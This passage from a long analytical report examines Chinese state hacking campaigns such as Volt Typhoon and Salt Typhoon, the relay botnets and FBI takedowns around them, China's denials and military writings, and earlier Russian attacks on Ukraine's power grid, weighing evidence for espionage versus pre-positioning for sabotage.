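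CBS News later listed the Port of Houston among the targets China is believed to have attacked, along with New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority and 13 gas pipeline operators. It gave no evidence that the unnamed state blamed for the Houston attack was China, and did not connect the attack with Volt Typhoon. The Houston case is therefore weak evidence for pre-positioning. Even if China was responsible, the defenders stopped the attack too early for anyone to learn whether the hackers meant to stay.

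Chinese-made cranes are a separate concern, though they are often discussed alongside hacking. The Chinese state-owned company ZPMC built most of the cranes that unload container ships at American ports. Investigators for two House committees reported in 2024 that some of these cranes had cellular modems that the ports had not ordered. A modem could let a supplier watch cargo or stop a crane, but a common reason to fit one is to diagnose faults remotely. Either way, the modems are a risk that comes with buying the equipment, not evidence that hackers have broken in. Replacing the cranes also wouldn't fix weaknesses in a port's office network, such as an unpatched firewall.

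### Salt Typhoon and the telephone carriers

Volt Typhoon's victims include communications companies, but the agencies do not describe the group eavesdropping on anyone. In one intrusion, the hackers installed software on a server that ran a call centre, and CISA describes the software only as a hidden channel for sending commands into the network.

Salt Typhoon ran the campaign that did involve eavesdropping. In 2024, Lostri discussed early press reports that the hackers had entered Verizon, AT&T and other providers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign spy agency could use those systems to learn which of its own people the FBI was watching. Lonergan and Poznansky recount that the hackers also got into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then about to take office. Lin, citing statements by American officials, says the hackers sought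 call records and selected communications. Call records are useful even without a recording of the call, because they show who called whom and when, and often roughly where they were.

In December 2024 the White House said that nine American carriers had been affected. Lin cites a Canadian report that hackers, probably from Salt Typhoon, had compromised telecommunications infrastructure in Canada, and CYFIRMA's *Typhoon in the Fifth Domain* (2025) reports that the campaign affected more than 80 countries. CYFIRMA, a security company, is not the best authority on either group. It also says that Volt Typhoon planted malware in American infrastructure, whereas the agencies stress that the group mostly operates without malware.

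On 27 August 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners issued advisory AA25-239A on Salt Typhoon. They warned that Chinese state hackers were targeting telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks around the world. Hotel and transport data, added to telephone records, would help anyone who wanted to track people's movements. The agencies also described how the hackers altered routers to keep long-term access, as Volt Typhoon does with the networks it enters. But according to the advisory's title, the stolen data feeds a "Global Espionage System". The agencies had described Volt Typhoon very differently eighteen months earlier.

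The FBI believes that the Salt Typhoon threat is now "largely contained", according to Axios.

### Is a spy's access also a reserve?

Lonergan and Poznansky think that American officials have confused the two groups, partly because Microsoft gave them similar names. They distinguish the groups by purpose and timing. China benefited from Salt Typhoon's access as soon as the first call records arrived, but it will benefit from Volt Typhoon's access only if it uses it later. Until then, the United States can still influence that decision. It is too late to deter a theft that has already happened, and threats against future spying are hard to believe when the United States spies on China too. For Salt Typhoon, they recommend cleaning up the networks, better defences and counterintelligence. For Volt Typhoon, they recommend above all deterring the war in which China would use the access. *Typhoons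 in Cyberspace*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also finds the two operations "profoundly different".

Lin puts both groups into what he calls the persistence model. In this model, hackers stay in a network long enough to learn how it works, who runs it and how its owners would restore it after a failure. The same access gives them intelligence, knowledge of targets and the option to act later. He contrasts this with Chinese contractors who break in quickly, sell what they find and don't much mind being identified.

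Lin's contrast with the contractors is useful, but he gives little evidence for grouping Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon together. His only source for what these hackers learn and why they stay is the February 2024 advisory, which is about Volt Typhoon. He gives no example of Salt Typhoon studying how a carrier would recover from an outage, or doing anything else that would be useless to a spy.

A better argument for Lin's side than the one he makes is that spies at a telephone carrier copy traffic by altering the same routers that carry it. Someone who can reconfigure a router can probably also stop the traffic, so Salt Typhoon may well have been able to disrupt telephone service, whatever its purpose. At a water utility, most of the information is on the office computers, so an intruder's search for operational technology (OT) suggests sabotage rather than spying. That sign did the most to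 distinguish the two at the utilities, but it is missing at the carriers because both can involve the same equipment.

Spies can also keep a way back in for later use. Axios gives an example unrelated to the carriers. In 2025, Chinese groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint servers, which organisations use to share documents, and stole the servers' cryptographic keys. Hackers with those keys can return even after the owner installs the patch, unless the owner also replaces the keys. Access gained for spying could therefore be used for sabotage years later.

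But shutting down an American carrier's routers, though technically possible, could be a bad choice for China. It would lose its ability to listen through them at the start of a war, when it would most want to know what Americans were saying. It would give up much less by using a foothold at a utility like Littleton, which produces little intelligence. Bureaucracy may also be an obstacle. Lin himself warns against treating China's hackers as one organisation, and notes that the Ministry of State Security works mainly on foreign intelligence while the armed forces have their own needs. If a spy agency controls the access to the carriers, the military would have to persuade it to give up one of its best sources.

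Salt Typhoon's victims do not belong in the count of organisations where China has pre-positioned itself. Counting them would require evidence that the hackers kept access to carrier equipment from which they never collected anything, or worked out which routers a region could not do without. Public accounts of Salt Typhoon include neither, though Dragos reports something close to the second in its pipeline case. Carriers should still plan for an outage, because an intruder's plans can change faster than a carrier can replace its routers.

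## What network telemetry and takedowns show

Investigators inside a utility can read its logs, but they see only one victim at a time. A company that carries internet traffic can see connections to many victims, and police with a warrant can sometimes take over the devices that the hackers hide behind. Since 2023, both kinds of evidence have shown Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups finding new hiding places when they lose old ones. Neither reveals much about what the hackers want, because an encrypted connection looks much the same from outside whether they are reading email or looking for the pump controls.

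### How a relay network hides an attacker

If a hacker in China uses an employee's password to sign in directly to a water utility in Massachusetts, the utility sees a Chinese address and may well block it. So the hacker instead connects to an entry point, typically a rented server, which forwards the traffic through several hijacked devices, the last of which is usually in the victim's region. The utility then sees a sign-in from a home broadband connection a few towns away, as it would if the employee were working from home. An investigator who traces the connection back finds somebody's router, and behind it another router, possibly in a different country.

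This layout comes from *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in April with agencies from nine other countries. The NCSC believes that most hackers linked to China now use networks of compromised devices. These are mainly home and small-office routers, along with web cameras, video recorders and other devices that are easy to break into in large numbers.

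Defenders have traditionally blocked lists of bad addresses. That works poorly against networks that may contain hundreds of thousands of devices and change all the time. The NCSC advises organisations at higher risk to accept connections only from a list of approved addresses. It also suggests requiring a digital certificate on the employee's computer, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to connect.

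Several hacking groups may share one relay network, and some of these networks also carry traffic for ordinary paying customers. An analyst who finds the same router behind two break-ins therefore can't conclude that the same group carried out both.

### What a carrier can see

Lumen runs part of the internet's backbone, which gives its research team, Black Lotus Labs, an unusually wide view of traffic, as McLaughlin explained in *Inside the investigation into a giant Chinese botnet* (2024). Carriers can keep flow records, which show the two addresses, the time and the amount of data for each connection, but not the content. If analysts know that hackers control a router, they can look for the server it keeps contacting, list the other devices that contact the same server, and see which organisations those devices connect to.

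A carrier's telemetry covers only the traffic that crosses its own network, and a connection from a hijacked router to a utility may be a failed attempt to get in. In an August 2026 report on a Chinese supplier of relay networks, Lumen found that the vast majority of the supplier's scanning traffic consisted of single packets. It treated stable two-way sessions that carried a lot of data as signs of a probable break-in. This rule is sensible, but the theft of a switchgear diagram can leave the same flow record as the theft of a payroll file.

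Lumen also sells security services, and it ended that report with a link to one of them. This sales interest is a reason to be more skeptical of its adjectives than of its basic findings, because the FBI later disrupted two networks Lumen had discovered.

### The KV botnet

*China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) reports that the KV botnet, a set of infected devices under one operator's control, had been active since at least February 2022. The FBI disrupted it in December 2023 and disclosed the operation in January 2024, which is probably why some accounts date the disruption to January.

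In an affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, an FBI agent told the court that investigators had identified hundreds of infected routers in the United States, and asked permission to use the botnet's own commands against it. Only an infected router would answer such a command, and its answer would include the addresses of the machines that controlled it. A federal rule allows a single magistrate judge to approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts.

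The FBI would then delete the malware and block the channels that the botnet used to reach the router. If any malware remained, the FBI would make it communicate only with itself. Investigators asked for permission to do this at any hour over 14 days and to delay telling the routers' owners. They feared that early publicity would let the hackers destroy evidence or change the malware.

Restarting a router removes the KV malware, but it also removes the FBI's block and leaves the flaw that let the hackers in. Most owners could not install a patch because the manufacturers no longer supported these models, so the lasting remedy was to buy a new router. The FBI's operation also did not address the break-ins at the utilities themselves, where the hackers could still use stolen passwords through other routers.

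The affidavit is good evidence that Volt Typhoon used these routers to hide break-ins at American organisations. It adds almost nothing about the group's purpose, for which the FBI agent quoted Microsoft's 2023 judgment about disrupting communications in a crisis. The agent needed only to show that the hackers had probably committed computer crimes, whether they were spies or saboteurs, so the warrant should not count as a second source for pre-positioning.

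### What the FBI left running

When researchers first described the KV botnet in December 2023, they noticed a separate cluster inside it, which they named JDY, that scanned the internet. The American operation took down the KV cluster, but JDY kept running, as Paganini (2026) reports in *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*.

By June 2026 the JDY botnet had grown from 650 devices to more than 1,500, and SC Media reported that it had spread to equipment from a wider range of makers, including Ubiquiti, DrayTek, Hikvision and Linksys. Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* describes a centrally controlled scanner that keeps an up-to-date map of the services that organisations expose to the internet. A utility remains on the map even after it removes an intruder. When someone discovers a new flaw in a firewall, hackers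 with such a map already know who owns that firewall and can try to break in before the owners install the patch.

JDY's connection to Volt Typhoon is looser than the KV botnet's. Lumen links JDY to Chinese state-backed hackers in general, including Volt Typhoon. JDY's scanning focused especially on American military networks, and mapping those would be as useful for espionage as for sabotage.

The number of devices in a network is a poor guide to its importance. Raptor Train, which the FBI disrupted in September 2024, had more than 200,000 devices, over a hundred times as many as JDY. The Justice Department connected it to a different Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, which used it for espionage, according to the British agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, Raptor Train's operators tried to stop the FBI during the takedown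 but failed. Texas Public Radio (2024) noted that tens of thousands of vulnerable routers and cameras still remained for the next botnet. Michael Horka, a researcher at Lumen, said that the vulnerable equipment came from about 30 manufacturers, so no single company could fix the problem.

Uren calls the pattern a "discover, disrupt, rebuild, and hack cycle". He points out that the FBI disrupted the KV botnet only after it had run for nearly two years, and Raptor Train only after more than four. A takedown that late removes a tool its owners have already put to good use, though it forces them to spend time and money on another.

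### Silent Train

Kapko reported that since late 2023 Volt Typhoon has used another way to hide, which Lumen calls Silent Train, and that it relied on Silent Train more heavily after the KV takedown. The dates are too close together to show whether the hackers built Silent Train in response to the FBI or already had it as a backup.

Unlike the KV botnet, Silent Train has no permanent set of devices to count or seize. The hackers break into devices, link a few of them into a chain, work through it and then take it apart. Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that they build and dismantle chains every day and can build a new one from different devices in less than two minutes. Sessions last about four hours on average. He described the number of devices in the network at any one moment as "effectively close to zero", although that can't be literally true while a chain is in use.

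The hackers have used more than 27 classes of device, including home routers, company firewalls, systems that manage employees' sign-ins and tools for running large networks. They consistently kept particular types of device for particular positions in the chain, and they cleaned up after themselves. This takes planning and suggests a team that tracks which devices it has broken into and what each is good for.

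They also used the chains to break into more equipment, sometimes through zero-days. Kapko lists campaigns against Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. All four are consoles from which one company can manage many machines or sites, often for customers. A hacker who gets into a service provider's console may be able to reach its customers without attacking each one separately. This may partly explain how a group that works so carefully has reached so many victims.

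A police operation like the one against the KV botnet would be hard to repeat here because, as Horka put it, "there isn't one network to take down". Lists of bad addresses also help less when a hacker may abandon a device within hours. The defences that still work are mostly those on the victim's side, such as the certificates the British agency recommends.

Horka warned against treating the hundreds of victims that Lumen notified as a complete count, because short-lived chains are easy to miss. The true total is probably higher, but the number of utilities could be much smaller, since many of the victims are other kinds of organisation. Adding Lumen's figure to the roughly 200 organisations on the FBI's 2023 list could count some victims twice.

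DiMolfetta's sources named both utilities and Energy Department facilities among those "affected". If they are right, the two kinds of victim suggest different motives. Any foreign spy would want access to the department's laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and do advanced research. A utility has much less to offer a spy, so an intrusion there may be a sign of pre-positioning. "Affected" could also mean anything from a hijacked firewall to an intruder in the control room.

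Horka was struck by how much work the hackers put into staying hidden, beyond the work of breaking in. A patient spy would do the same, so Volt Typhoon's concealment doesn't show that it is preparing for sabotage. Horka's *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train* describes another Chinese group, Lilac Typhoon, that moved from a conventional network of hijacked routers to chains of devices without malware. Volt Typhoon's victims are a better clue to its purpose, but analysts recognise the group partly by its interest in infrastructure, which is likely to bias the list of known victims towards infrastructure.

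### QScan and QTRouter

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized the internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The department said this had made both inoperable (MeriTalk). According to court documents unsealed in the Southern District of California, the platforms belonged to QTFY, a state-sponsored group employed by a private company in Nanjing (GovTech Review, *US DoJ and FBI seize Chinese hacking platforms*, 2026). The documents also say that QTFY's customers included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army (The Washington Times, 2026).

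The government attributes these platforms to QTFY, not to Volt Typhoon, but they show how a Chinese state hacker can obtain a relay network without building one.

QScan, the scouting tool, held more than 200 ready-made exploits and handled over two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, NSA and the American military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF). QTRouter, a physical router with modified software, hid the customer, who could use it to choose a chain of relays to the target.

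Some of those relays were hijacked devices, and others came from a commercial service that people in China pay for to get around state internet censorship. Lumen found that the supplier bought premium subscriptions to the service, so government hackers' traffic left through the same servers as traffic from thousands of people watching videos. It also found that most of the important infrastructure sectors QScan had probed later received connections through these relays. Lumen took this as a sign that scouting led to break-ins, though it said customers may also use the two systems separately.

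The announcement lists famous targets, but a dated list of QTFY's activity from the FBI, NSA and CNMF shows that a "target" may be an organisation the hackers stole data from or one whose firewall they only tested. QTFY scanned the Senate in March 2026 but did not get in, and it failed to break into an American power company in 2025. Other attempts succeeded. In May 2024 the group exploited a flaw in Check Point equipment and took data from more than 300 organisations around the world, including American defence contractors and universities. That September it used zero-days at three Energy Department laboratories.

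Much of this looks like espionage. The entry closest to pre-positioning is from 2021, when QTFY installed remote-control malware on computers in Taiwan's energy sector. The FBI, NSA and CNMF don't say what the malware was for, and it could also have been used for espionage.

QTFY's customers also make the purpose of an intrusion harder to determine. The company had government clients, and its staff included former members of the Chinese armed forces. The staff also bought and sold access to victims' networks on a freelance market. Investigators found signs that government personnel in four parts of China had used QTRouter. If an intelligence officer and a soldier can rent the same relay, investigators who find it in a utility's logs can't tell from that alone which of them used it. Someone may also acquire access for spying and sell it to a customer who wants it for a war.

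Lumen argues that a shared supplier is a weak point because taking it down hurts several hacking campaigns at once. That seems right but incomplete. Uren explains that the seizure was possible because the designers had written fixed domain names into both platforms. But a domain costs a few dollars, and QTFY had already moved both systems to a new one in December 2025. The company is in Nanjing, beyond the reach of an American court, and nothing suggests that the seizure destroyed its database of almost ten years of scans. Silent Train may not have a fixed address to seize.

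### Did Volt Typhoon fail?

In July 2025 Kristina Walter, who led the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a conference at Fordham University that Volt Typhoon had failed. According to The Record, she said the hackers had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time so that they could disrupt them if necessary. She credited the government and private companies with working out how the group used legitimate passwords and teaching others to hunt for this activity.

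Volt Typhoon's plan depended on going unnoticed, and investigators found footholds that had lasted five years. Each victim that rebuilt its network and changed its passwords, as Littleton did, took away access that the hackers had spent months or years acquiring.

The later findings make Walter's claim hard to accept for the campaign as a whole. Silent Train had been running for well over a year when she spoke, and Lumen kept finding victims. Dragos also reported intrusions into American pipelines in its review of 2025. The NSA may not have known about all of this, or Walter may have meant only the break-ins that the agencies had publicly described.

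She may have been right about the old footholds, and the group may have gained new ones since. Lumen's count doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how many victims had already removed the hackers once. Clearing a network achieves little if the hackers often break back in, but a low rate of repeat break-ins would suggest that they mostly move on to easier targets.

A victim can remove the hackers' access on its own by closing the accounts and repairing the firewall. But most of what the hackers need to regain access is outside the victim's network: the diagrams they have already stolen, the scanner's map, the unused zero-days and the relay devices. A utility can't take these away from them. The FBI can take some of the relay devices, but Horka thinks that stopping the hackers from rebuilding is "a much harder problem to solve".

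Getting back into a utility takes longer than the two minutes needed to build a chain, which only brings the hackers to the edge of the utility's network. At one water organisation, they took nine months to get from there to the edge of the controls. A second attempt would probably be faster because they would know the layout, but they would still need a new flaw or password and a route to the pumps. If a utility removes them a month before a crisis, they may not get back in time, but removing them three years before may achieve very little if the utility then leaves the next firewall unpatched.

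## What Chinese officials and military writings say

China's government publicly denies any connection with Volt Typhoon. The only reported remark that may contradict this denial came at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, where a Chinese diplomat linked the break-ins to American support for Taiwan.

### The Geneva meeting

*In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) described the meeting four months later. About a dozen officials from the two countries met for half a day. Nate Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace in the outgoing Biden administration, led the American side.

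The Americans warned that China didn't seem to understand how dangerous it was to pre-position in civilian infrastructure, or how much the United States would see it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey doubt that Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the break-ins were a result of American military backing for Taiwan.

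Neither Wang nor his colleagues said outright that China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. Other outlets soon dropped these qualifications. Taiwan News left "most of" out of its quotation, and SecurityWeek reported that the Chinese had "confirmed" the attacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) was closer with his headline, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*.

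The whole account comes from current and former American officials who declined to be named, some of whom heard about the meeting only afterwards. The newspaper cites no Chinese participant and does not quote any sentence of Wang's. The Biden White House and Donald Trump's transition team both received detailed summaries, but neither has published them. The Chinese embassy did not answer specific questions about the meeting and accused the United States of smearing China. The foreign ministry later rejected the story as a "distortion of facts", according to a Global Times headline that a reader posted under Schneier's article.

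Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that a Chinese official would probably acknowledge such hacking, even privately, only on orders from the top. If so, the remark also resolved the Americans' doubts about what Xi knew. But Cary's argument assumes that Wang did acknowledge it. Wang had just heard the words "act of war" and might simply have replied with his government's main grievance.

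Still, the remark is hard to reconcile with China's official story that criminals did the hacking, since a criminal gang has no reason to care about American policy on Taiwan. The remark is therefore some evidence of the state's involvement, but weaker evidence of what the hackers wanted when they broke in. They had been in some networks since 2019, and the United States had already exposed them by the time Wang spoke, so China revealed little by hinting at a purpose.

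### The public denials

In April 2024, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian described Volt Typhoon as a ransomware group with no state backing, the state-run Global Times reported. Ransomware groups lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. Lin relied on China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), which published three reports on the group that year with the Chinese security company 360.

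In its first report, *Volt Typhoon: A Conspiratorial Swindling Campaign*, CVERC argued that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to get more money from Congress. It pointed out that the heads of the agencies testified about the group on 31 January 2024, days before the president's budget was due. It also noted that Lumen had won a $110 million military contract a month before it linked the KV botnet to Volt Typhoon.

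In July CVERC added a different motive, saying that American intelligence agencies wanted to keep their powers under Section 702, a law that lets them collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Lin now blamed the NSA, the FBI and others for a disinformation campaign, according to Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024).

In October, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) claimed that Volt Typhoon was a false-flag operation that American agencies had staged to look Chinese. It cited Marble, a leaked American toolkit that can insert Chinese or Russian text into malicious code. It said that the American base on Guam was a source of cyber attacks on China and had never been a victim of Volt Typhoon. It also objected to the word "pre-position", which it said the NSA itself used for planting backdoors in network equipment being shipped to foreign customers.

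The two stories blame different culprits, a gang that breaks into utilities for money and an American agency that pretends to be Chinese. CVERC tried to reconcile them by saying that American agencies can imitate criminal gangs, but it gave no evidence that they had done so here. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* found that the October report offered nothing new and relied on old leaked documents. Those documents support the complaint that the United States breaks into foreign networks on a large scale, which makes American indignation less convincing, but they are not evidence of who broke into American utilities.

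### The case for a ransomware gang

CVERC's main technical argument starts with 29 malware samples that Microsoft and the five governments had listed in May 2023. CVERC looked them up on VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses suspicious files, and found 13. VirusTotal associated those 13 with five internet addresses. CVERC then found all five addresses in a report by the security company ThreatMon about a ransomware group called Dark Power, where they were in a list hidden under the picture on the back cover. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was probably a criminal group too.

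ThreatMon rejected this. Its chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, said in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims* that the company's research did not support a connection and that nobody in the American government had pressured it. He said the company had removed technical indicators from the report because later analysis suggested they might be wrong. CVERC was apparently right that ThreatMon had changed its report, but the reason ThreatMon gave is an ordinary one. Trellix, another company CVERC cited, also denied that its research showed any link.

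Even a correct list of addresses would prove little. Services like VirusTotal run a file on a test computer and record which addresses the computer contacts. Windows contacts some addresses on its own, for example to look for updates, so the records for unrelated files can list the same addresses. Two of CVERC's five addresses appeared with all 13 samples, which could mean that one attacker was behind them all, or only that all 13 ran on Windows. Knowing who operated the addresses would have helped to tell which explanation was right, but CVERC did not say.

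Dark Power and Volt Typhoon also behave differently. Dark Power left ransom notes, because a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while Volt Typhoon's hackers have spent years trying not to be noticed. ThreatMon first saw Dark Power in January 2023, well after Volt Typhoon's campaign had begun. Malware samples are a poor way to identify Volt Typhoon anyway, because its hackers mostly work without malware.

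CVERC also claimed that American experts disagreed with one another. The security company Mandiant had written that it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon break into a certain Ivanti device, while CISA warned that the group was exploiting such devices. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* explains that Mandiant was describing only what it had seen itself.

CVERC was right that in May 2023 neither Microsoft nor the governments published the evidence that tied the hackers to the Chinese state. When Check Your Fact asked CISA about the Chinese claims, its executive director, Brandon Wales, replied that the findings of February 2024 came from work with several victims. That is a good answer to the charge that the agencies invented the break-ins, but it doesn't show how they identified the intruders. The financial motives are a reason to check what agencies and security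 companies say, but they aren't the only witnesses to the break-ins. Littleton's utility had to rebuild its network and had nothing obvious to gain from a hoax.

### What China's military wanted from cyber attacks

Chinese military writings can show whether China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had a use for the kind of access that intruders had to Littleton's network, but not who the intruders were.

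Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, traces their interest to 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, about her book *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, she says that China's leader, Jiang Zemin, concluded that his country had too little leverage over the United States and told the PLA to urgently find more. Small groups of officers studied the war and made recommendations.

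The PLA recommended weapons that could do serious damage without crossing the nuclear threshold: cyber attacks, anti-satellite weapons and accurate conventional missiles. China would threaten to escalate a war with these weapons and leave its opponent to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham calls this policy "strategic substitution". The two obvious alternatives had serious problems. An adviser who had overseen the country's nuclear weapons design doubted that threatening to use nuclear weapons first would work against an opponent that had them too. Building conventional forces strong enough to win a war over Taiwan would take too long.

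Around 2000, she reports, PLA authors wrote excitedly about what such weapons could do to a technologically advanced enemy. They thought "information deterrence", which included the threat of cyber attacks, was much more credible than nuclear deterrence. Few people would believe China would start a nuclear war over an American convoy, but they might believe it would turn off the power at a port.

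In Cunningham's account, the weapons that suit this policy threaten large-scale damage to an enemy's society, armed forces or allies, and are hard to defend against. At a talk summarised in Synergy's *Book Talk* (2026), she said cyber attacks could target, for example, the command, control and information systems that armed forces use to see what is happening and pass on orders.

Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon describe a broader change in military thinking in *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026). Chinese leaders use "informatization" to mean rebuilding the economy, the government and the armed forces around information networks. In 2022 Xi said the military's network and information systems were playing an "unprecedentedly prominent role" in modern war. Officers who believe their own forces depend on networks have good reason to attack the networks that support enemy forces.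 But this is an inference from general statements, and none of the passages that these scholars quote or summarise mentions small-town water utilities.

This enthusiasm had faded by about 2010, when China had become much more dependent on computers itself and its leaders worried about retaliation. Cunningham says that they placed offensive cyber operations under stricter command. More recently, Chinese analysts have studied Russia's disappointing cyber attacks in Ukraine and asked whether such attacks are useful for coercion. Volt Typhoon's known break-ins all came after the shift around 2010, so the writings of 2000 cannot fully explain them. The stricter command makes it a little less likely that the hackers were acting without their leaders' knowledge, though leaders who insist on approving an attack may not ask to approve each break-in.

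In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Ben Buchanan and Cunningham found that Chinese writers recognised how hard it is to distinguish an attack from preparation for one, but did not discuss the danger that a government that finds intruders during a crisis may expect an attack and strike first. Four years later, the Americans in Geneva complained of much the same omission.

### Three accounts of the purpose

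The simplest explanation is that China wants to delay the arrival of American forces in a war over Taiwan. Joseph Lin's "selective paralysis" is a version of this explanation. It fits the interest in Guam and in pipelines. It also accounts for the secrecy, because the access can delay forces without anyone knowing about it beforehand. It is less convincing for a town like Littleton. The writings that Cunningham describes support it only partly, since they are mainly about coercion. One limit of strategic substitution she lists is that the enemy can keep fighting a conventional war.

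Others think China wants to stop the United States from intervening at all, which would benefit it much more than a delay. An American president might hesitate to defend Taiwan if doing so meant power and water outages at home, so civilian targets like Littleton make sense for this purpose. This account has the best support in Chinese military thought, and most of the American delegation in Geneva understood Wang's remarks this way. Cary told the Journal that China wants American officials to know that it has the capability and is willing to use it. An opinion piece, ThreatBeat's *We've seen what China's 'Typhoons' can do*, goes further and argues that China values the fear itself. But all the public evidence of a threat dates from after the group's exposure in May 2023, and the hackers had spent years before that hiding their intrusions.

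China may also have no settled plan. Buchanan and Cunningham explain that an effective attack usually depends on detailed knowledge of one particular network, and that an attacker has to gather much of it from inside. It is almost certainly too late to start once a crisis has begun, so a military that thinks it might want to disrupt American ports in ten years has to start breaking in well before its leaders have decided anything. The industrial security consultant Dale Peterson argues in *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure* that other countries do the same and that governments on all sides tolerate a certain amount of it. Cary, in an interview with Lostri, found it very hard to say at what point in a conflict China would attack civilian infrastructure, and Chinese leaders may not know either.

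This last account is hard to test because it fits almost any evidence. The FBI's unpublished list of victims might help. A list made up mostly of ports and fuel depots would suggest a plan to slow American forces, while a scattered one would look more like a collection of options. From the public evidence, it seems most likely that the PLA began by collecting options, mainly for use in a war over Taiwan, and that after the Americans found the access, Chinese officials saw its value as a threat.

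### Threatening with something hidden

A problem with the deterrence account is that a threat works only if the other side knows about it, but a utility that learns about an intruder changes its passwords and repairs its firewall. If China proved that it could turn off the water in a particular town, it would probably lose that ability.

A vague threat can avoid this problem, because American leaders can know that Chinese hackers are in many networks without knowing which ones, and then they can't remove them all. Wang reportedly linked the break-ins to Taiwan without saying that China was behind them, which would fit this approach. Public denials don't weaken the threat, because the officials it is meant for have already heard it in private. An open admission would add little to the threat and would make retaliation easier to justify.

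China also didn't have to reveal the intrusions itself, because American agencies did so when they warned the public. The fear remained even after the hackers lost the footholds that investigators found.

Losing access also matters less to a group that keeps breaking into new networks, as Lumen found Volt Typhoon doing. Such a group can risk some of its access to send a warning, while a foothold that takes years to build is too valuable to use that way.

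China could instead stay hidden until a crisis and then cause a small outage as a warning. This is the most dangerous option, because an outage meant to keep the United States out of a war could help bring it in. Buchanan and Cunningham argue that the victim may miss an intruder's signals or not believe them, and may decide it is safest to assume that an attack is coming.

In *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (2026), Adam Segal and Matt Ferren call for a strategy against China's leverage. They begin with Iranian hackers' attacks on American water utilities in July 2026, some of which caused a loss of pressure, and argue that these do not show the full extent of the threat to infrastructure. The attacks may still have helped China, without China losing any of its own access, by showing American leaders what a hacker can do to a water system.

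The peacetime leverage that Ferren and colleagues describe in *The Cyber Gap* doesn't require anyone to make a threat. A president who believes that the water could fail in dozens of towns will take that into account before sending ships. Removing the hackers from one network after another may not change this much, because the president can never be sure that they are all gone. Ferren and colleagues accept that China will keep finding ways in. Among other measures, they want to stop single break-ins from spreading to thousands of other victims. If American leaders were confident that a town could get its water back within a day, they would have less reason to give way, even with the hackers still inside.

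## How access held in reserve has performed in conflicts

Volt Typhoon is not publicly known to have used its access to disrupt anything, so the best evidence of how such access performs comes from other states that broke into a network in advance and later attacked through it. Most documented cases are Russian attacks on Ukraine. The United States and Israel appear to have done something similar in Venezuela and Iran in 2026, although many of the details come from unnamed officials.

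### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They had first emailed staff Word and Excel files that installed malware, then stolen passwords and used them to reach the control systems. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, found that weak defences would have let the hackers stay for six months or more to learn how the networks worked. The hackers opened the breakers through the distributors' own control software and used malware only to help them get in and to slow the recovery.

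Until that afternoon, the intrusion would have been hard to tell from espionage. According to E&E News' *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, the stolen passwords let the hackers switch from spying to attacking whenever they had a reason to.

According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, the power came back within one to six hours because staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Repairing the three companies' computers took months. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, though they thought the companies would see it very differently.

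A year later Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time it used Industroyer, malware built to attack power equipment. In April 2022, during the invasion, Sandworm tried to use a new version against high-voltage substations, according to the Slovak security company ESET (2022). The Ukrainian government's response team found that the hackers had entered the power company no later than February and had scheduled the shutdown for the evening of 8 April (The Record, *Researchers find new malware variant after stopping attack on Ukrainian energy provider*, 2022).

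The hackers who targeted a Ukrainian energy provider in 2022 had prepared thoroughly. They targeted eight substations and had wipers (malware that erases disks) ready for three operating systems, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study backed by the American government. ESET found that the malware was compiled on 23 March, more than two weeks before the planned attack, CyberScoop (2022) reported. Ukrainian officials said that defenders had prevented blackouts for more than two million people. But Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia attempts to hack Ukrainian energy provider* mentions a leaked government document saying the hackers briefly shut down nine substations. The defence may therefore have been less complete than the officials suggested.

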